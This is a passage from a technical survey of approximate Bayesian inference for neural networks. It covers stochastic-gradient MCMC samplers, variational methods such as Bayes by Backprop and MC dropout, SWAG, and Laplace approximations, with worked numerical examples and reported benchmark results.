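The preconditioned sampler gives larger steps and more noise to weights with small gradients, which usually lie in flat directions. On MNIST, a network with two layers of 1,200 hidden units misclassified 1.24% of test images with this sampler, 1.40% with SGLD and 1.47% with SGD. A wider prior reduced the preconditioned sampler's error to 1.14%. With a convolutional network, its error was 0.45%, compared with 0.82% for SGD.

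These results are weak evidence about the true posterior. Wenzel and colleagues report that an implementation mistake sharpened the posterior with a temperature of $1/\sqrt N$, which is about 0.004 for MNIST's 60,000 training images.

Because $G$ changes with the weights, the recipe requires the correction $\Gamma$, the rate at which $G$ changes. Li and colleagues also omitted this term from the preconditioned sampler to save computation. They derived a bound in which the omission adds an error of order $(1-\rho)^2/\rho^3$, about 0.0001 for $\rho=0.99$, and called the effect negligible.

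Rajpal and colleagues disagree, citing a 2024 analysis by Rensmeyer and Niggemann. In one dimension, a sampler without $\Gamma$ converges to the posterior divided by $G$. If two regions each hold half of the posterior probability and $G$ is twice as large in the first, the chain takes larger steps in the first region and leaves it sooner, so it spends a third of its time there instead of half.

How much this matters depends on how far the chain moves while $G$ is being averaged. With $\rho=0.99$, $G$ reflects roughly the last 100 minibatches. If the chain crosses most of the posterior in that time, $G$ is nearly constant and the bias is small. With small steps the chain barely moves, so $G$ depends on its current position. Shrinking the step size therefore removes SGLD's other errors but not this one.

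Wenzel and colleagues avoided the problem by holding $G$ constant between updates, since a constant preconditioner needs no correction. About once per pass through the data, they froze the weights and estimated a new preconditioner from about 32 minibatches. Rajpal and colleagues instead adapt a single step size shared by all the weights and reweight the samples. Omitting $\Gamma$ remains common, according to *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026), which also uses the RMSprop preconditioner and calls the term essential in principle.

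### Cyclical step sizes

Large steps move quickly and sample inaccurately, while small steps do the reverse. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 to alternate between them. Their step size starts high, falls along a cosine curve to nearly zero over a cycle of $L$ steps, and then jumps back up:

$$\epsilon_t=\frac{\epsilon_0}{2}\Bigl[1+\cos\Bigl(\frac{\pi\,(t\bmod L)}{L}\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The early part of each cycle can move the chain to a new region of the posterior, and the late part settles it there. Wenzel and colleagues' version saves one set of weights at the end of each cycle.

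On the 1,000-point problem, a constant step size of $10^{-6}$ gives a more accurate variance in less time than cycles do. A cycle of 1,000 steps that starts at $\epsilon_0=10^{-4}$ ends with a variance about 28% too large, because the step size falls too fast for the chain to lose its early excess. With 10,000 steps the excess is about 6%. But this posterior has only one peak, and cycles are meant for posteriors with several, where a chain with small steps might never leave the region in which it started.

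Wenzel and colleagues built a sampler that combined momentum, an occasionally updated preconditioner, and cyclical step sizes. They also found that the original code of Zhang and colleagues, like that of Li and colleagues, accidentally sharpened the posterior. The code of Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 0.0045. Zhang and colleagues added a study of temperature when they revised their paper.

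## Fitting a distribution over weights by gradient descent, 2011–2020

Preconditioning and cyclical step sizes speed up SG-MCMC, but gradient noise still distorts the distribution it samples. Variational inference avoids this problem by optimising instead of sampling. The user picks a simple family of distributions $q_\theta(w)$, such as independent normal distributions with one mean and one variance per weight. Gradient descent then adjusts $\theta$ until $q_\theta$ is as close as possible to the posterior. If no member of the family resembles the posterior, longer training does not remove the error.

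### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference usually measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q_\theta$ to the posterior. This divergence contains the intractable $p(D)$, but only as a separate constant:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\bigr)=\log p(D)-\mathcal L(\theta),\qquad \mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{q_\theta}\bigl[\log p(D\mid w)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\theta\,\|\,p(w)\bigr).$$

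A KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal L$ never exceeds $\log p(D)$. Statisticians call $p(D)$ the evidence and $\mathcal L$ the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Adjusting $\theta$ to raise the ELBO lowers the KL divergence between $q_\theta$ and the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO's data term is high when networks drawn from $q_\theta$ fit the training labels, and its KL term grows as $q_\theta$ moves away from the prior.

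If weight $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ under $q_\theta$, and the prior is normal with variance $\alpha^2$, the KL term is

$$\sum_j\left[\log\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_j}+\frac{\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2}{2\alpha^2}-\frac12\right].$$

The $\mu_j^2$ term is ordinary weight decay. The logarithm keeps $q_\theta$ from collapsing to a point, because it grows without limit as $\sigma_j$ shrinks. With $\alpha=1$, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05 contributes 2.62 nats, while a weight whose distribution matches the prior contributes nothing.

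This objective was in use before it had its current name. Hinton and van Camp argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training outputs. They limited the information by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and adapting the noise level during training. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves learned a mean and a variance for every weight, and described the loss as the bits needed to transmit the errors plus the bits needed to transmit the weights. The weight in the example takes 3.8 bits to transmit. Earlier variational methods worked only for a few simple architectures, but Graves's worked for most.

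### One training step

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, made Graves's gradients unbiased and allowed priors that are not normal. They named their method Bayes by Backprop. It relies on writing a random weight as a fixed function of its parameters and of noise that does not depend on them, so that ordinary backpropagation reaches the parameters. One step goes as follows:

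1. Draw a standard normal number $\varepsilon$ for each weight.
2. Form the weights $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$. Here $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$, and training adjusts $\rho$, which keeps $\sigma$ positive.
3. Run a minibatch through the network with these weights and backpropagate to get $g=\nabla\tilde U(w)$, the same gradient that SGLD uses.
4. Move the mean against $g$, and move $\rho$ against $(\varepsilon g-1/\sigma)/(1+e^{-\rho})$.

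The term $\varepsilon g$ is large when moving a weight away from its mean worsens the fit, and it pushes $\sigma$ down. The term $1/\sigma$ comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence and pushes $\sigma$ up.

Suppose we estimate the mean of 1,000 observations, computing gradients on all the data and adjusting $\sigma$ directly. Let $\mu$ be 0.02 above the centre of the posterior and $\sigma=0.05$. A draw of $\varepsilon=1.2$ puts the weight 0.08 above the centre, so the gradient for $\mu$ is $g=1{,}000\times0.08=80$ and the gradient for $\sigma$ is $1.2\times80-20=76$. A draw of $-1.2$ gives $-40$ for $\mu$ and 28 for $\sigma$. Averaged over all draws, the gradients are 20 for $\mu$ and 30 for $\sigma$. A single draw can therefore move $\mu$ the wrong way, but over many steps $\sigma$ settles where $1{,}000\,\sigma=1/\sigma$, at 0.032. This is the correct posterior standard deviation, because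 the posterior here is normal and the family being fitted includes it.

The method stores two numbers per weight, doubling the number of parameters. Blundell and colleagues found that each iteration took about twice as long as one with dropout. Sampling the weights also adds noise to the gradients. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, attributes part of this noise to typical draws lying far from the mean in high dimensions, and proposes a modified distribution whose draws stay closer to it.

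Blundell and colleagues tested the method on MNIST's handwritten digits, training on 50,000 images. For networks with two layers of 1,200 units, the test errors were 1.88% with SGD, 1.36% with dropout and 2.04% with Bayes by Backprop under a normal prior. Replacing the normal prior with a mixture of a wide and a very narrow normal distribution cut the Bayes by Backprop error to 1.32%. These classification errors do not measure calibration. In a small regression problem, the method's predictive intervals widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network stayed confident.

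### Why independent weights understate variance

Suppose the true posterior over two weights is normal, with both variances equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A factorised Gaussian treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent the correlation. At the optimum, $1/\sigma_j^2$ equals the average curvature of $U$ in the direction of weight $j$ with the other weight held still. For a normal posterior, that curvature is the diagonal entry of the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix):

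$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both fitted variances are therefore $1-0.81=0.19$. This is the variance that one weight would have if the other were known exactly.

Setting both variances to their true value of 1 would raise the divergence from 0.83 to 3.43 nats. The posterior is a narrow diagonal ridge, and a wide round distribution puts much of its probability off the ridge, where the posterior has almost none. The KL divergence from $q_\theta$ to the posterior penalises this much more heavily than missing the ends of the ridge.

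The effect on a prediction depends on how it combines the weights. The sum $w_1+w_2$ has a true variance of 3.8 and a fitted variance of 0.38, a tenth of the true value. The difference $w_1-w_2$ has a true variance of 0.2, so its fitted variance, also 0.38, is nearly twice the true value. Understating the variances of individual weights can therefore make some predictions overconfident and others underconfident.

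In 1992, MacKay rejected diagonal approximations for neural networks because of strong correlations between weights. But a full covariance matrix is hard to compute and store. A layer that connects 1,200 units to 1,200 others has 1.44 million weights, and their covariance matrix has about $10^{12}$ distinct entries.

### Dropout at test time

Many networks already had random weights during training because they used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step to reduce overfitting. Practitioners normally disable it for prediction. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on, running each input through the network $T$ times with different units switched off, and averaging the outputs.

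They justified this as variational inference. Switching off a unit sets a whole column of a weight matrix to zero, so dropout draws weights from a distribution

$$W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z),\qquad z_j\in\{0,1\},$$

where $M$ is the matrix that training learns and each $z_j$ is 1 with a fixed probability. Gal and Ghahramani showed that the usual dropout loss with weight decay approximates the negative ELBO for this family, up to scaling, when the decay coefficient matches the prior. Training therefore stays the same, and existing networks can supply uncertainty estimates. The passes can run in parallel, and about ten give a reasonable estimate of the mean.

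On ten regression datasets, test-time dropout had a higher log predictive density than both Graves's method and probabilistic backpropagation, another approximation. Dropping units at random explains only part of this lead. On the Boston housing data, the log predictive density was −2.90 for Graves's method and −2.46 for dropout. The same network with the dropout probability set to zero reached −2.59, which closes about 70% of the gap.

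Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the uncertainty from dropout does not shrink as data accumulate. They proved that with a fixed dropout rate and regulariser, duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. For example, a network with one weight $m$ outputs $zm$, where $z$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and is fitted by least squares to observations whose average is 1. The best $m$ is 1, so the standard deviation of the output is 0.3 however many observations there are. If the observations have variance 1, this is about right for 10 observations, where the posterior standard deviation is 0.32, but about ten times too large for 1,000.

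Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, had already called a fixed dropout rate degenerate for representing uncertainty. Earlier work tuned the rate by grid search, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Gal and colleagues replaced dropout's binary masks with continuous approximations, so that gradient descent could learn the rate by optimizing the ELBO. When they increased the size of an artificial dataset from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the model's uncertainty about the function also fell. Osband and colleagues acknowledge the improvement but point out that nothing guarantees how fast this uncertainty shrinks.

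Another objection is that the dropout distribution puts all its probability on isolated points, whereas the posterior is spread continuously. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) shows that this mismatch leaves the standard variational objective undefined, and that Gal and Ghahramani's workarounds can be made rigorous as limits of well-defined problems.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, fitted a regression model with ten weights, for which dropout allows only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ functions. The true function was not among them, so it had probability zero. That alone is a minor flaw, since any finite set of posterior samples also misses the exact truth. A more serious one is that every function uses the same learned weights with some set to zero, so the distribution has many peaks even when the true posterior has one, and the peaks' positions do not reflect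 what the data leave uncertain. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout in effect changes the model and its prior.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Weight distributions matter mainly through the predictions they produce. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked whether these approximations can be confident near two clusters of training data and uncertain between them. They studied networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output $\psi(a)=\max(0,a)$. If the first layer's weights are fixed and the output weights $w_i$ are independent, the variance of the output is

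$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[w_i]\;\psi\bigl(a_i(x)\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i$ is the input to unit $i$ and $b$ is the output bias. Along any line, each term is zero on one side and rises as a square on the other. A sum of such curves is convex, so it cannot have a hump between two low points. This is exactly the situation with dropout if no inputs are dropped. For a factorised Gaussian, whose first layer is also random, Foong and colleagues proved a slightly looser bound: on certain line segments, the variance never exceeds the sum of the variances at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it cannot exceed 0.14 between them. Correlated weights could escape the limit, because negative covariances can cancel variance at the data and leave it high elsewhere.

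The exact posterior is much more uncertain between the clusters of data than near them. Foong and colleagues compared the factorised Gaussian and dropout approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with a Gaussian process, the limit of a Bayesian neural network as its layers become infinitely wide, for which exact inference is possible. These two references agreed closely on this. Both approximations were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

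Two hidden layers remove the limit in principle, because both families can then match any continuous mean and variance function as closely as desired. The proof for the factorised Gaussian uses one unit for the mean and another for the desired standard deviation, which a random output weight with mean 0 and variance 1 then multiplies. But training did not find such solutions, and in deeper networks both approximations were often about ten times too confident between the clusters. Even when Foong and colleagues started from a fit that had the hump, optimising the ELBO removed it, so the objective caused at least part of the problem.

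They also tested the consequences on a naval-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs. Each model started with five labelled points and chose 50 more, always taking the point it was most uncertain about. Each pair in the table gives the test error with chosen points, then with random ones. Always predicting the average gives an error near 1.

| Method | One hidden layer | Four hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
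| Gaussian process | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by uncertainty was much worse than choosing them at random. Under the factorised Gaussian, this method never sampled the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four layers, it was no longer worse than random choice, but it was hardly better.

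Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend simple weight distributions in deep networks. Without activation functions, a network's layers multiply into a single matrix, and the entries of a product of three random matrices can all be correlated even when the individual weights are independent. They also prove that a network with independent weights and two hidden layers, the second of them wide enough, can match any well-behaved predictive distribution, though they concede that training may not find that solution. Responding to Foong and colleagues, they argue that the bound for one hidden layer covers only certain lines, does not apply to classification decisions, and weakens exponentially with input dimension. With ten inputs, the bound would allow the variance in the middle to be 1,024 times the average at the surrounding corners. They also note that Foong and colleagues'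 experiments used small networks and little data.

Farquhar and colleagues' experiments support a narrower claim. They sampled the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights and found that the disadvantage of a diagonal Gaussian relative to a full-covariance one shrank considerably as depth increased. However, they started every chain at the optimum of a factorised Gaussian fit, so they explored regions that such fits already favour. They also cite results on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, as evidence that covariance matters little in large models. For SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during SGD, the diagonal and low-rank versions had similar negative log-likelihoods on one architecture, 0.86 and 0.83. But the diagonal version's expected calibration error was more than twice as large, 0.046 against 0.020. In another comparison, between two different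 training methods, the diagonal one had the lower calibration error, 0.029 against 0.080.

The two groups mostly agree on the theory, but one draws its evidence from small regression problems and the other from large classifiers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a reference posterior is harder to obtain for large classifiers.

### The weight on the KL term

Many of the variational networks that predicted well did not optimise the true ELBO. Wenzel and colleagues listed published systems that multiplied the KL term by 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 or, in one case, a factor between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. As of early 2020, they knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well without an adjustment of this kind. In the ImageNet comparison where the diagonal method was better calibrated, both methods came from papers on that list.

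Simple arithmetic suggests why the full KL term hurts predictions. Guessing evenly among ten digits gives an NLL of 2.30 nats per image, or about 115,000 nats over 50,000 images. If the prior's predictions are roughly this uninformative, training cannot improve the data term by much more than that. Divided among the 2.4 million weights of the MNIST network, this improvement can offset a KL of about 0.05 nats per weight. A weight with mean zero and a KL of 0.05 nats still has 79% of the prior's standard deviation. Most weights therefore have to stay close to the prior, and their noise disturbs the predictions.

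Blundell and colleagues kept the total weight of the KL term at one but distributed it unevenly across minibatches. In each pass through the data, the first minibatch carried half of the weight, the second a quarter, and so on, so the tenth carried about 0.1%. The rest of the roughly 390 minibatches trained the network almost entirely on the likelihood. Multiplying the whole KL term by 1/10 departs further from the standard objective because it tempers the likelihood, as if every training example had appeared ten times.

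## Gaussian posteriors built around one trained network, 2017–2021

Training a network as usual and then fitting a normal distribution around the trained weights takes less computation than SG-MCMC or variational inference, which both replace ordinary training. David MacKay did this for small networks in 1992, using the curvature of the loss. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers extended his method to large networks. They also found that they could fit the distribution to the weights SGD passes through late in training.

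### The distribution that SGD settles into

When SGD runs with a constant learning rate, gradient noise keeps pushing the weights away from a minimum while the gradient pulls them back. In the long run, the weights follow a stationary distribution around the minimum. Mandt and colleagues proposed choosing the learning rate so that this distribution resembles the posterior, without injecting noise into the updates.

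Take the 1,000-point problem again, with $\lambda=1{,}000$ and $V=100{,}000$. With learning rate $\ell$, one step of SGD changes the distance $d_t$ from the centre to

$$d_{t+1}=(1-\ell\lambda)\,d_t+\text{noise of variance }\ell^2V .$$

Balancing shrinkage against noise, as for SGLD, gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\frac{\ell V}{\lambda\,(2-\ell\lambda)} .$$

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives the same formula for any one-dimensional quadratic. The posterior variance is $1/\lambda$, so the two agree when $\ell V=2-\ell\lambda$, or

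$$\ell=\frac{2}{V+\lambda}=\frac{2}{101{,}000}\approx1.98\times10^{-5}.$$

At this learning rate, plain SGD samples the posterior with the correct variance. The effect of the starting point falls to about a third in 50 steps, or 500 example gradients, compared with 20,000 for SGLD, whose variance was 2.5% too large. But SGD needs the right learning rate, because its distribution collapses to a point as the rate shrinks, whereas SGLD's approaches the posterior.

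A network has many weights and needs the matrix version. Let $\Lambda$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ at the minimum (the Hessian), so that the posterior nearby is roughly normal with covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$. Let $V$ now be the covariance matrix of the gradient noise. One step multiplies the distance by $I-\ell\Lambda$ and adds noise with covariance $\ell^2V$, so the stationary covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies $\Sigma=(I-\ell\Lambda)\Sigma(I-\ell\Lambda)+\ell^2V$, which simplifies to

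$$\Lambda\Sigma+\Sigma\Lambda-\ell\,\Lambda\Sigma\Lambda=\ell V .$$

Mandt and colleagues treated SGD as a continuous process, which drops the third term. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) kept the term and showed that it has a large effect at large learning rates.

Putting the posterior covariance $\Sigma=\Lambda^{-1}$ into this equation gives $\ell V=2I-\ell\Lambda$. For small learning rates, SGD therefore samples the posterior only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, and real gradient noise is not. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so the noise covariance depends on the average outer product of the per-example gradients. If the model describes the data well, this is close to the curvature, and $V\approx(N/B)\Lambda$. Liu and colleagues call the approximation somewhat crude, though researchers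 often use it. The stationary covariance is then

$$\Sigma=\frac{\ell N}{B}\,(2I-\ell\Lambda)^{-1}\approx\frac{\ell N}{2B}\,I .$$

The distribution of SGD iterates around a minimum is spherical because steeper directions have both a stronger pull toward the minimum and stronger gradient noise, and the two effects cancel. But the posterior is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones.

Take two weights with posterior precisions 1,000 and 10, again with $N/B=100$. No single learning rate suits both:

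| Learning rate | Variance relative to posterior, precision 1,000 | Variance relative to posterior, precision 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.98\times10^{-5}$ (exact for the first weight) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| $3.96\times10^{-5}$ (Mandt and colleagues' optimum) | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| $1.98\times10^{-3}$ (exact for the second weight) | 10,000 | 1.00 |

The middle row uses the learning rate that minimises the KL divergence to the posterior in the continuous theory, which is $2d/\mathrm{tr}(V)$ for $d$ weights. This row stays close to the first because the noisier weight dominates the trace. In the last row, the continuous theory predicts a variance 100 times too large for the first weight. The finite steps are nearly large enough to make SGD diverge, and they add another factor of 100.

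Mandt and colleagues found that momentum changes the scale of the distribution but not its shape, so it does not help. In the continuous theory, replacing the learning rate with the matrix $2V^{-1}$ gives the exact posterior. On a linear regression with eight features and 45,730 data points, the KL divergence to the posterior was 1,001 with a single learning rate, 678 with a separate rate for each weight, and 1.8 with the full matrix, compared with 4.5 for SGLD. The full matrix has $d^2$ entries, which makes it impractical for a large network.

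Uneven noise remains a problem for newer samplers that rely on minibatch noise alone. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, tested one on a ten-dimensional normal distribution with very unequal variances. The sampler's squared bias was 0.003 when the noise was equal in all directions and 0.245 when it was not. Rescaling each weight by its estimated noise reduced the bias from 0.245 to 0.038.

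Averaging also restores the shape of the posterior. The average of $T$ successive SGD iterates has covariance of about $\Lambda^{-1}V\Lambda^{-1}/T$. With $V=(N/B)\Lambda$ and one full pass through the data ($T=N/B$), this equals the posterior covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$. Mandt and colleagues conclude that, under their optimistic assumptions, one pass yields one posterior sample, and that no sampler can do better without extra knowledge of where the noise comes from, such as the knowledge control variates use. The averaging scheme works only if $N/B$ is large compared with the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest. In the two-weight example both are 100, so the condition fails even there.

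### SWAG

Deep networks violate the theory's assumptions more seriously. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tested these assumptions on image classifiers. The total gradient noise was nearly constant late in training, as the theory requires. But the formula for the optimal learning rate gave values of 1 to 4, while practitioners would use 0.1 or less. The theory also assumes that the loss near the end of training is a quadratic bowl, which curves upward in every direction, but the Hessian of one network had eigenvalues from −272 to 3,580.

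Maddox and colleagues therefore dropped the attempt to derive the right learning rate and simply measured the distribution of the SGD iterates. Their method, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian), builds on a technique from *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). That technique continues training at a fairly high constant learning rate and averages the weights along the way, which improves accuracy at almost no extra cost. SWAG also records how far the weights spread around their average:

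1. Start from a trained network and continue SGD at a constant learning rate, saving statistics about once per epoch.
2. Keep a running average $\bar w$ of the weights and a running average of their squares. The difference $\overline{w^2}-\bar w^2$ gives a variance $s_j^2$ for each weight.
3. Store the last $K$ deviations of the weights from their running average as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. Maddox and colleagues used $K=20$.
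4. Draw networks from a normal distribution with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $\tfrac12\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(s^2)+\hat D\hat D^{\top}/(K-1)\bigr)$.

The factor of one half is there because each of the two parts already contains the variance of the weights. A draw needs only two sets of standard normal numbers, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with $K$ entries:

$$w=\bar w+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,s\odot z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2 ,$$

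where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. SWAG stores $K+2=22$ copies of the network. For 10 million weights at four bytes each, that is 880 megabytes, which need not sit on the GPU. The full covariance matrix would take about 200 terabytes.

Mixing the two parts this way halves every correlation. If the iterates had the covariance from the earlier two-weight example, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, SWAG would keep the variances but reduce the correlation to 0.45. The sum of the weights would have a variance of 2.9 instead of 3.8, and their difference would have a variance of 1.1 instead of 0.2. A factorised Gaussian gives a variance of 0.38 for both.

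Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging the predictions of 30 drawn networks. The table gives the test results for two architectures:

| Method | Wide residual network: NLL | ECE | 164-layer residual network: NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.796 | 0.048 | 0.947 | 0.101 |
| Averaged weights | 0.668 | 0.068 | 0.737 | 0.070 |
| Averaged weights, temperature scaling | 0.613 | 0.022 | 0.677 | 0.018 |
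| SWAG, diagonal part only | 0.615 | 0.032 | 0.684 | 0.024 |
| SWAG | 0.608 | 0.011 | 0.660 | 0.059 |
| Laplace, sampled | 0.769 | 0.038 | 0.788 | 0.016 |
| SGLD | 0.678 | 0.030 | 0.698 | 0.036 |

SWAG had the lowest NLL on both networks, but on the wide network about two thirds of its improvement over SGD came from averaging the weights, which produces a single network, not a distribution. Temperature scaling closed most of the remaining gap with one forward pass instead of 30, although it needs held-out data. On the deeper network, SWAG was clearly worse calibrated than temperature scaling. On the easier CIFAR-10, the averaged weights alone had a slightly lower NLL than SWAG on the wide network.

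SWAG's advantage was larger when the test images came from a different source. Maddox and colleagues trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, which has similar classes but different photographs. All three methods were still badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.156 for SGD, 0.137 for averaged weights with temperature scaling and 0.102 for SWAG.

The SGLD results are a weak reference for the posterior because Maddox and colleagues had to multiply the noise by 0.0005 to stop the sampler from diverging.

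It is unclear how closely SWAG's distribution matches the posterior. In the directions where the iterates varied most, the loss contours lined up well with the fitted Gaussian, and the loss was flattest where SWAG's variance was largest. But 20 deviations span a tiny part of a space with millions of dimensions, and Maddox and colleagues expected SWAG to understate the variance in random directions. In support of SWAG, they cite a theoretical result that the iterates have the same covariance as the posterior when the model is correct. That result applies to averages of iterates, or to runs whose learning rate decays, whereas SWAG records single iterates at a constant rate. For single iterates at a constant rate, the matrix equation above predicts a spherical covariance if the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature. The overall width of SWAG's Gaussian also depends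 on the learning rate, which users in practice choose by NLL on held-out data.

### The Laplace approximation

MacKay's method takes its covariance from the shape of the loss. Expand $U$ around its minimum $\hat w$, where the first derivative is zero:

$$U(w)\approx U(\hat w)+\tfrac12(w-\hat w)^{\top}\Lambda\,(w-\hat w).$$

Since the posterior is proportional to $e^{-U}$, this approximates it with a normal distribution with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$. Its width does not depend on a learning rate or on gradient noise. The approximation is exact in the 1,000-point problem, but it can be badly wrong in others because it uses the curvature at a single point. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) notes that it can put probability where the posterior has little.

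The method works on any network that someone has already trained, even a downloaded one, but the Hessian of a large network causes two difficulties. One is that it may have negative eigenvalues, as Maddox and colleagues found, and then its inverse is not a valid covariance. The usual remedy is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. Let $J(x)$ contain the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights at $\hat w$, and let $S_n$ contain the second derivatives of the loss on example $n$ with respect to the outputs. For a normal prior with variance $\alpha^2$, the matrix that replaces the Hessian is

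$$\Lambda\approx\sum_{n}J(x_n)^{\top}S_n\,J(x_n)+\frac{1}{\alpha^2}I .$$

This leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself and has no negative eigenvalues.

The other difficulty is size. For a layer joining 1,200 units to 1,200 others, the curvature matrix is as large as the full covariance matrix that variational methods avoid. Diagonal matrices miss the strong correlations that MacKay had warned about, so in 2018 Ritter, Botev and Barber turned to Kronecker factors, a tool from optimisation, according to *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021). The gradient for a layer's weight matrix on one example is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ at its outputs. If the two are treated as independent, the layer's curvature becomes

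$$\Lambda_{\text{layer}}\approx N\;\mathbb E\bigl[aa^{\top}\bigr]\otimes\mathbb E\bigl[gg^{\top}\bigr],$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. For the 1,200-unit layer, the two factors have about 1.44 million distinct entries between them, almost the same as a diagonal matrix. The approximation keeps correlations within a layer and drops those between layers.

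Adding the prior is awkward because the sum of a Kronecker product and a multiple of the identity is not generally a Kronecker product. A common shortcut adds $1/\alpha$ times the identity to each factor. This creates extra positive terms in the product, so it overstates the precision and makes the distribution too narrow. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) describe an alternative that uses the eigendecomposition of each factor to add the prior exactly.

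### Predicting with a linearised network

Networks drawn from a Laplace approximation often fit even the training data badly. A network with two weights and output $w_1w_2$ shows how this happens. Suppose the 1,000 training observations have mean 1 and variance 1, and the prior on each weight has variance 1. The minimum is near $(1,1)$. Raising both weights equally changes the output, so the Gauss–Newton precision in that direction is 2,001. Raising one and lowering the other equally leaves the output unchanged to first order, so only the prior limits this movement and the precision is 1.

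A draw one standard deviation away in the loose direction gives weights of about 1.71 and 0.29, whose product is 0.5. The average prediction over many draws is also 0.5, although the data imply an output of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.03. This happens because the true posterior bends along the curve $w_1w_2=1$, while the Gaussian extends in a straight line away from it.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, traced the problem to an inconsistency. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of a different model, in which the network is replaced by its linear approximation around $\hat w$. They argued that predictions should come from that model too:

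$$f(x,w)\approx f(x,\hat w)+J(x)(w-\hat w),\qquad f(x)\sim N\bigl(f(x,\hat w),\;J(x)\,\Lambda^{-1}J(x)^{\top}\bigr).$$

In the two-weight example, this gives the correct mean of 1 and variance of $2/2{,}001\approx0.001$ without sampling any weights.

For a classifier, the normal distribution over outputs still has to become a probability. With two classes, an output of mean $f$ and variance $s^2$, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the probit approximation gives

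$$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{f}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

An output of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 without uncertainty and 0.86 if $s^2=10$. The formula never changes which of the two classes is more likely. It works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input.

### The last layer only

The least computationally demanding version fixes every layer except the last at its trained values. A final layer with 512 inputs and 10 classes has 5,120 weights. Their full covariance has 13 million distinct entries and fits in 52 megabytes. The outputs are linear in these weights, so linearisation introduces no error.

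Even a Gaussian on only the last layer's weights limits confidence far from the data. A network of rectified linear units becomes linear far enough along any straight line, so its output $f$ keeps growing and an ordinary classifier's confidence approaches 1. With the Gaussian, the output's standard deviation $s$ grows at the same pace as $f$. If the two are equal, the probability levels off at about 0.83. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves bounds of this kind for both last-layer and all-layer Laplace approximations.

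Daxberger and colleagues compared many combinations of these choices on small image datasets and released software for them. Diagonal matrices did much worse than Kronecker factors. For already trained networks, a Gaussian posterior over only the last layer's weights usually predicted better than one over all the weights, because it underfitted less. They recommended using the last layer with Kronecker factors, a Gauss–Newton matrix and the probit formula as the default.

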